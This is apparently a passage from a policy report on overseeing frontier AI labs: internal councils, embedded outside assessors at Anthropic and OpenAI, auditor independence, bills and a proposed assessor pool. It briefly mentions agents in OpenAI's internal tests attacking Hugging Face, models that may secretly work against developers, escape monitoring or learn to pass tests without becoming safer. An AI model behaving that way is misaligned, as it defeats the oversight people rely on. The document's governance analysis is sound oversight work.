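Google DeepMind relies on groups of its own staff for oversight. Its Responsibility and Safety Council checks research and products against Google's AI principles and recommends whether a project should go ahead and on what conditions. Two senior executives have chaired it. The AGI Safety Council, which DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg has led, deals with extreme risks from future systems. The company's 2025 *Frontier Safety Framework* requires an "appropriate" governance body to approve the safety case before the company releases a model with certain dangerous abilities.

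Google appoints, pays and can reassign every member of these councils, so they fail the simplest tests of formal independence. They resemble a bank's internal Shariah department more than its Shariah board. Their advantage is access to information, since staff who work on the models can raise a problem months before a launch, while an outside committee may hear about it from a briefing the week before. Google says the councils help hold its work to its principles, and they may do this well for problems that managers want to fix.

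The councils are less suited to problems that managers would prefer to ignore. In August 2025, 60 British members of parliament accused Google of breaking a public safety commitment by releasing its Gemini 2.5 Pro model weeks before publishing details of the safety tests. Google said it was meeting its commitments. Outsiders cannot tell whether either council objected to the timing.

DeepMind has tried to obtain more independent oversight. When Google bought the lab in 2014, it agreed to set up an ethics board, but it never published the members' names. DeepMind later spent years negotiating for a separate legal structure that would have given it more autonomy, but the talks ended in 2021 without one. Google therefore has no equivalent of the founders' share or the foundation at its rivals, and its ordinary corporate hierarchy makes the final decision on a risky model.

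### What outsiders cannot see

Some of the most useful evidence already exists, but the public cannot read it.

| Record | Who has it | What it could show |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's contract giving its safety committee a right of approval | OpenAI, which had to give California's attorney general a copy | Whether the right covers training and internal use as well as releases |
| The September 2024 resolution that defines the committee's authority | OpenAI's nonprofit board | What the committee may decide without the full board |
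| The committee's minutes on delayed models | OpenAI | How long the delays lasted, what they changed and who disagreed |
| Anthropic's trust agreement, unpublished as of early October 2026 | Anthropic and the trustees | Who can remove a trustee or dissolve the trust |
| The recommendations of Google DeepMind's councils | Google | How often managers launched something against a council's advice |

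Companies have good reasons to keep some oversight board records private. Minutes about a dangerous model might describe how to use it in an attack, and members may speak more frankly if they do not expect their words to be published. These reasons do not apply to a contract that defines a committee's powers, or to a count of the releases it has delayed. The 2025 agreements require OpenAI to publish an annual report on its mission, and Not For Private Gain has asked the company to include the contract's wording, the committee's staffing, and the dates and reasons for any delays.

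If Anthropic listed its shares on the stock market, US rules would require it to report within four business days if a director resigned over a disagreement with the company about its operations, policies or practices. The rule would cover Narasimhan and Liddell, but not the trustees, because they are not directors. If a trustee resigned in protest, Anthropic could announce the departure without giving the reason.

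## Outside assessors and proposals for appointing and paying AI overseers

OpenAI's safety committee and Anthropic's trustees depend heavily on what their companies tell them. In late 2026 both companies began letting outside evaluators work inside their offices and look at some of the evidence directly. These embedded assessors have continuing access under an agreement with the company. They can report what they find but cannot stop a release.

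Earlier outside testing was much more limited. METR, a nonprofit that studies whether AI developers might lose control of their systems, tested GPT-4 and Claude in 2023. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* explains that this work should not be called an audit, because METR had signed confidentiality agreements and had no right to share its findings outside the labs. OpenAI has since let various outside groups test early versions of its models before release. But Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the attack on Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

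### METR inside Anthropic

In September 2026 Dario Amodei promised outside evaluators continuing, "employee-like" access to Anthropic. On 15 October Anthropic announced that a team from METR had started (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). EconoTimes reported that six METR employees received company equipment and workspace and could use internal tools (*Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). Boero reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) that Anthropic can make METR remove some sensitive information from its reports but cannot veto them.

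Amodei compared the arrangement to regulators stationing examiners inside large banks. The access may be similar, but a bank cannot choose or dismiss its examiners. Anthropic chose METR, and Gyges (2026) objects in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that Anthropic could take back any authority METR has.

Gyges also doubts METR's independence. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some lab staff. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have to step aside. Bruynseels and Cardinaels linked such friendships to worse accounts at listed companies, so the worry is reasonable, although METR has at least disclosed the ties.

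METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published in November, examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose the redactions, and it published a table of important evidence that it could and could not discuss.

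A British House of Commons committee then asked about the redactions. White (2026), who heads Anthropic's UK and Ireland business, replied on 4 December that the company could not give the committee the unredacted report, and accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". Redaction therefore lowers the chance that someone exposes a wrong approval (p in the approval inequality), even when the assessor is honest and the lab has a good reason for secrecy.

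Anthropic also uses SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and the consulting firm Accenture, though it gives them less access and narrower rights to publish. Anthropic says evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. Accenture is too large to depend on Anthropic, but it helps its clients adopt Claude, so it has a business reason to stay on good terms with the company.

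### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November and announced that the company had signed agreements with METR and three other organisations. Apollo Research will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will review OpenAI's own tests of how models behave. Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, will help monitor and debug training.

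The terms differ between assessors. The table compares METR's arrangement at Anthropic with the two OpenAI arrangements that assessors have described in the most detail, in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).

| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
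| Who chose the assessor? | Anthropic | OpenAI, which must also approve each embedded employee | OpenAI |
| How long does it last? | Anthropic has promised continuing access, but can withdraw it | Six weeks, with a fuller assessment intended for early 2027 | Four months |
| What access does it give? | Access similar to an employee's, for six people | A handful of models, selected tests, and records of earlier training and testing | Selected models, training data and monitoring records, for six people |
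| What can the lab keep out of the report? | Certain sensitive information | Non-public information, and all results on models used only inside OpenAI | Confidential information, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable |
| Can the assessor say that the limits affected its conclusions? | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. It can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish its requests and OpenAI's refusals. If OpenAI refused access to a model's training records, for example, readers would at least know that Transluce had asked for them.

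The ban on publishing results about internal models is harder to defend. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were running in OpenAI's internal tests, and Transluce could find a similar problem in an unreleased model and be unable to publish it. But OpenAI's safety committee will receive the complete report, and Transluce can take disputes directly to the committee. Committee members who have depended on managers for information will therefore have at least one report that managers did not write.

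Another limit is that Apollo Research cannot publish information from conversations with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's explanation of this rule. If an engineer mentioned that a monitor had been off for a week, Apollo would need OpenAI's confirmation or a log to publish that. The rule guards against gossip and misunderstanding, but it also gives OpenAI some control over what its staff can reveal. Apollo can say publicly when OpenAI has declined to confirm something.

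METR will search for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards models for success. OpenAI chose the run, and METR sets its own priorities within it. Goodfire's work is less like an audit because it is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks it looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Refusing that much money suggests some independence, but it is awkward for Goodfire to assess a company that might buy it.

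OpenAI can also affect the timing of reports. In September it published seven principles for outside assessors, one of which gives a lab time to fix problems before publication (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). A delay is sensible if a report describes a security hole that attackers could use, but less so if it finds that a safety argument is weak, because publishing that finding would not help attackers.

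Sam Altman had promised in September to match Anthropic's offer of employee-level access. Many safety researchers told NPR that the programme fell far short of this (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Mowshowitz agrees, but he praises the choice of assessors and points out that no one was forcing OpenAI to do anything. Both judgements are fair, because the pilots give outsiders more access than they had before but are temporary.

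### What assessors accept from labs

Most of these organisations have a policy on money from AI companies.

| Organisation | Cash from labs | Computing and other support |
|---|---|---|
| METR | None, and no donations from employees of the leading labs | Accepts "significant free tokens", meaning free use of models |
| Transluce | None for the OpenAI pilot | OpenAI covers computing, devices and workspace |
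| Apollo Research | Generally asks the organisations it works for to pay a market rate | OpenAI supplies tools and computing for the pilot |
| AVERI, an institute that works on AI auditing | None from the leading AI companies or their executives | Accepts credits from six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI |

METR is funded mainly by donations. Apollo Research defends taking payment in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), arguing that evaluators deserve fair compensation, as in other industries. It refuses payment that depends on the result, and it takes no grants or investments from organisations it evaluates. It also removes staff from an evaluation if they have a financial interest in the company. FAR.AI takes a middle position in *We are committed to transparency*, capping income from AI developers at 10% of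 the research group's revenue. AVERI's policy appears in MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026).

Refusing cash removes the most obvious part of F, the fee in the approval inequality, but an assessor also wants access. Transluce hopes to return to OpenAI in 2027 for a deeper assessment, but the two have not settled the details. If a harsh report made that less likely, Transluce would have something to lose even though OpenAI pays it nothing. An assessor that needs $2 million of computing a year (an invented figure) also depends on the lab about as much if it receives free credits as if it receives the money.

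Unpaid work also limits how much an assessor can do. Barnes, who founded METR, has said the organization competes directly with the labs for staff. Donors have funded this unpaid work so far, but a system that covers every major lab each year may need a steadier source of income.

### Auditors under the White House accord

Companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September 2026. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026) reported that six of them (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December.

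The commitments are voluntary, and the companies hire their own auditors. The same basic arrangement produced unreliable pollution audits in Gujarat before the trial there. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, a month after the hiring deadline, so a company can pick its auditor before anyone knows exactly what the auditor will have to check.

Anthropic says the pledge is to work with independent external "auditors or evaluators", two terms that can cover very different jobs. An auditor might check all of a company's safety commitments every year, while an evaluator might study one training run for six weeks. OpenAI presents its November pilots as part of meeting the accord. If a short study of selected models is enough to meet it, the accord will add little to what the labs were already doing.

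### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic publishes risk reports in which it argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. METR reviews parts of these reports and has already reached several conclusions unfavorable to Anthropic.

In one review, METR (2026) examined Anthropic's claim that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of its own staff. METR thought the survey had too few participants and poorly framed questions, and noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the claim on Anthropic's evidence alone, but accepted it because later evidence, including METR's own tests, indicated that the model could not do the research.

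METR published its original review alongside an updated one that accounted for changes Anthropic planned to make, and told readers to rely on the original. This is good practice because the updated review alone would not have shown readers how weak the first argument was.

METR's October 2026 *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* examined Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models were unlikely to cause catastrophic harm by pursuing goals their developers did not intend. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause such harm. It gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training. It called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

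METR agreed with the conclusion but explained that it rested on the models' limits, which gives readers a reason to doubt it as soon as a much stronger model appears. An assessor that wanted to please Anthropic could easily have left that out. Unwelcome findings like this one, and like the fatwas that cost Ullah's banks money, are better evidence of independence than any policy on fees.

But Anthropic did not have to withdraw or delay a model because of the review, and it could truthfully tell customers that METR had agreed with its conclusion. Nobody knows whether METR would keep its access after concluding that a profitable model was too dangerous to use.

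METR also relied partly on examples that Anthropic withheld from the public. Those examples made METR think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Readers therefore had to trust METR's account of evidence that was unfavourable to Anthropic. In an earlier review of the research section, described in METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR tried to mark each place where non-public evidence had influenced its conclusions. These marks show readers how much they are taking on trust, but readers still cannot check the evidence.

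### Proposals for choosing and paying overseers

*How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) divides the design of such a board into five choices: its responsibilities, legal structure, members, decision-making process and resources. It offers a set of options rather than one design for every company. The new arrangements leave much of this design open. For example, the METR team at Anthropic has good access and is legally separate from the company, but it has no decision to make.

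The legal structure of a board's funding affects how much control the firm keeps over the money. In 2019 Facebook put $130 million into an irrevocable trust to pay for its Oversight Board, which reviews decisions about posts. Facebook could not take the money back after an unwelcome ruling, but it could refuse to add more when the trust ran low. A trust therefore delays the pressure on a board that needs the firm to renew its funding, and may not remove it.

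Another proposal is to put government employees inside the labs. A lab could not pick or dismiss them, and they could have legal power to demand documents. They might also have security clearance, which would make it easier for the government to share intelligence about attacks. Hiring them at government salaries would be difficult, since nonprofits already struggle to compete with the labs for staff. A government may also want its country's labs to move quickly, or want to use their models itself.

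In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Clark proposed licensing private regulators. A government would set the outcomes it wanted, such as a maximum rate of serious accidents, and license private organisations to achieve them. Each AI company would have to buy oversight from one of these competing organisations. A licence gives the overseer something large to lose, which raises L. But if companies choose their overseer, they can still look for a lenient one, and the government has to notice the leniency before it can withdraw the licence.

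Under a levy, AI companies would pay for oversight without choosing their overseers. Miles Brundage, who leads AVERI, has raised pooled industry funding as one way to pay for audits at a larger scale, according to MINT Research. US listed companies have long paid a levy to fund the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects their auditors. The amount depends mainly on a company's market value, and the company cannot reduce it by complaining about an inspection.

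In May 2010 the US Senate voted 64 to 35 to create such a system for credit ratings. A board would assign an agency to rate each new complex financial product, so that the issuer could not choose. Critics argued that agencies with guaranteed work would have less reason to do it well. The final Dodd–Frank Act replaced the plan with a study, and the Securities and Exchange Commission never adopted the plan. An assignment system needs some other way to encourage good work, such as dropping agencies whose ratings prove inaccurate.

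### The bills in Congress

As of 4 December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals to regulate the most advanced AI, none of which had become law, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), by the news site Transformer. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, without overriding stronger state laws. The table also includes a draft that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress (*Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, The Next Web, 2026).

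| Proposal | Who is behind it | How it differs from the others |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat | Sets no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat | Requires the government's approval before a company releases an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft | Its backers include one Republican | Puts government evaluators inside AI companies, makes developers liable for some unintended actions by their models, and allows limits on how fast capabilities grow |
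| Anthropic's draft | Anthropic | Lets evaluators work without a licence, and lets the government block a model only by showing a court that a catastrophe is imminent |

Safety advocates criticised Anthropic's draft as weaker than the main bill already before Congress. The draft would also have overridden some state laws, but Anthropic said the wording of that provision was not precise enough and would be rewritten. White's letter mentions a later essay in which Amodei called for a speed limit on AI systems that improve their successors. That idea resembles part of the SAFE AI Act, but the resemblance does not show that Amodei supports the bill.

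The SAFE AI Act would make the biggest change to how assessors are appointed. An evaluator paid by the government would not have to worry about whether a lab would invite them back. However, most of the draft's measures would not take effect for 18 months, and until then the labs would keep choosing their own assessors.

The MONITOR Act would give a verdict legal force by requiring a company to get approval before releasing a model. Independence would then matter more, because a refusal could cost a lab billions of dollars. Under Anthropic's draft, an evaluator could warn of a serious danger and the model could stay on sale unless a court agreed that catastrophe was imminent. A lab would have less reason to pressure such an evaluator, but only because the evaluator's warning could not by itself take the model off sale.

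### A central pool for six labs

Legislators could add a central fund to any of these bills. In a hypothetical example, a law requires six labs to pay for assessments through a fund they do not control.

Each lab gets a team of six assessors, the number METR has at Anthropic and Apollo will have at OpenAI. If each assessor costs $1 million a year, including a competitive salary, security and travel, each team costs $6 million and the six teams cost $36 million. Backchecks cost another $7.2 million and running the pool costs $4.8 million, for a total of $48 million. The cost per team is close to the $5 million or so that METR (2025) thought each of its main lines of work could use in 2026.

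The labs split half the cost equally and half in proportion to what they spend on computing.

| Lab | Share of the six labs' computing spending | Equal part | Proportional part | Annual contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 35% | $4.0 million | $8.4 million | $12.4 million |
| B | 25% | $4.0 million | $6.0 million | $10.0 million |
| C | 20% | $4.0 million | $4.8 million | $8.8 million |
| D | 10% | $4.0 million | $2.4 million | $6.4 million |
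| E | 6% | $4.0 million | $1.4 million | $5.4 million |
| F | 4% | $4.0 million | $1.0 million | $5.0 million |

If the labs paid only in proportion to spending, Lab A would provide 35% of the pool's income. The mixed formula reduces this to 26%, so the pool depends less on its largest payer. The pool also keeps a year's costs in reserve, in case a lab withholds its contribution during a dispute.

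Four organisations qualify as assessors, and none may cover more than two labs at once. The pool assigns them by a public draw. Each serves a lab for three years and then may not serve it again for six. The terms are staggered so that two labs change assessors every year. A lab can object to an assessor only for a listed reason, such as the assessor owning shares in the lab, and cannot end a term early.

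If the six labs could choose among the four organisations, they might all hire one known to be lenient. Under the pool, that organisation covers at most two labs, and neither can keep it for more than three years. An assessor also gains nothing by pleasing a lab, because the lab has no say in its next assignment. This avoids the renewal problem seen with auditors in South Korea.

Every year the assessor reports its factual findings and says whether the evidence supports the lab's claim that its risks are acceptable. It can answer yes, no, or that the evidence is not sufficient to tell. The pool publishes the answer within 30 days, even if the lab needs longer to remove secrets from the supporting evidence. A lab that disagrees can ask for a second assessor, whom the pool also picks by lot, so that a mistaken refusal can be corrected. The pool publishes both answers, so the lab cannot hide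 that it asked twice.

For the backchecks, another organisation rechecks 10 randomly chosen factual findings out of every 50. If five of the 50 are wrong, there is a 69% chance that the backcheck includes at least one of them. Over three annual reports with the same error rate, the chance rises to 97%. The pool may remove an assessor for repeated serious errors, but it must publish the reason.

The Gujarat trial did not test its parts separately, so dropping random assignment or backchecks to save money might weaken an AI pool more than expected.

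### Too few assessors

The scheme needs 36 people inside the labs, plus several more for the backchecks. METR, among the best-known organisations in the field, lists only 27 technical staff on its website, apart from its leaders. It could not supply the pool even if it stopped all its other work.

Rules to protect secrets would worsen the shortage of assessors. If assessors had to wait a year after a three-year term before entering a rival lab, the pool would need about 48 people to keep 36 working. The draw would also become predictable, because a lab already assessed by two of the four organisations would have only two left, and a conflict of interest could rule out one of those.

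The pool could start with fewer labs, or assign assessors to topics instead of labs. One team might examine how all six labs monitor their models, while another tests whether the models can escape that monitoring. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* shows that one assessor can cover several companies, since Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part. Assigning assessors by topic needs fewer specialists and makes the labs easier to compare. But a team may repeat the same mistake at every lab, as a Shariah scholar who sits on every bank's board might.

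### Secrets and redactions

Labs would share secrets with assessors who might later work inside a competitor. Like the two banks that shared the scholar Elgari, the labs would have to rely on the assessors' discretion. An AI lab's training methods may be worth far more than a bank's product, so some labs would probably give a rotating assessor as little information as the law allowed.

OpenAI's protocols already include conflict-of-interest disclosures and cooling-off periods. A pool could add secure rooms inside each lab, where assessors can examine the evidence but not copy it. Redaction is a harder problem, because a lab that decides what to remove can hide embarrassing facts as well as valuable ones, and outsiders cannot tell which it has removed.

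Under a pool, an official with technical advisers could decide which passages of a report to withhold. The lab would explain how publishing each passage might help a competitor or an attacker, and the official would have 30 days to rule. The regulator and the lab's own oversight body would receive the complete report. Anthropic might well have won most of these disputes over METR's November report, because information about how it speeds up its research is useful to rivals. But the House of Commons committee would have had a decision from someone other than Anthropic.

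### No agreed standard

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control. Companies' safety claims are often too vague to verify, and a model may have learned to do well on the tests without becoming safer. Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, would prefer assessors to investigate open questions and publish as much evidence as possible rather than certify that a lab is safe.

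This is a serious problem for the pool's yes-or-no question. Suppose an assessor plants 100 signs of misbehaviour in a lab's records, and the lab's monitor catches 96. A backcheck can confirm the figure of 96 but not whether missing four is acceptable, and two honest assessors might disagree about that. One lab could then pass and another fail with identical monitors, only because they drew different assessors.

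A regulator could reduce this unfairness by setting a minimum, such as 98 out of 100, once it knows enough to choose one. Until then, the pool could publish two assessors' answers for each lab and give the factual findings more prominence than either answer. As with Shariah scholars, the pool should not pay assessors for agreeing with each other.

Cotra adds that published evidence lets outsiders evaluate the evaluators and makes it harder for a company to get away with hiring overly friendly ones. It would do the same for a pool. If an assessor answered yes despite reporting that a monitor had missed 40 of 100 planted signs, other researchers could see that something was wrong without an agreed standard.

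### Who watches the pool

A draw would assign assessors to labs, but the pool's manager would still decide who qualifies for it. A manager who wanted to please the labs could exclude strict assessors on technical grounds, and every later draw would still look fair.

US banking shows how a regulator that depends on fees can come under pressure. Banks pay the agencies that supervise them, and before 2011 some could choose their supervisor by changing their legal form. In 2007 the mortgage lender Countrywide moved to the Office of Thrift Supervision, which relied on fees from the firms it oversaw and had a reputation for leniency. Congress abolished that office after the financial crisis. A compulsory levy with a single pool would prevent AI labs from choosing their overseer in this way, though they could still lobby Congress to cut the levy.

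Staff who hope to work in the industry are another weakness. In 2018 US prosecutors charged six people over leaks from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to the accounting firm KPMG. Former employees of the board who had joined KPMG obtained confidential lists of the audits that inspectors planned to check. A lab that knew which ten findings a backcheck would cover could make sure those ten were in order. The pool should therefore draw the findings at the last moment, and its staff should have to wait before taking a job at a lab.

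Governments could also capture the manager, as they might a national Shariah board. A president who wanted a model for the military could replace a manager who opposed this. A fixed, non-renewable six-year term would help, as would splitting the appointments between Congress, the president and a scientific body. None of the six labs should have a vote.

Even so, a captured pool could do more damage than one captured assessor, because it would cover all six labs. The Government Accountability Office could test the pool, as it tested medical review boards, by giving assessors a fictitious safety case with a serious flaw. Labs should also stay free to invite other evaluators at their own expense. If METR or a university kept finding problems that the pool's assessors had missed, Congress would have reason to examine how the manager was choosing assessors.
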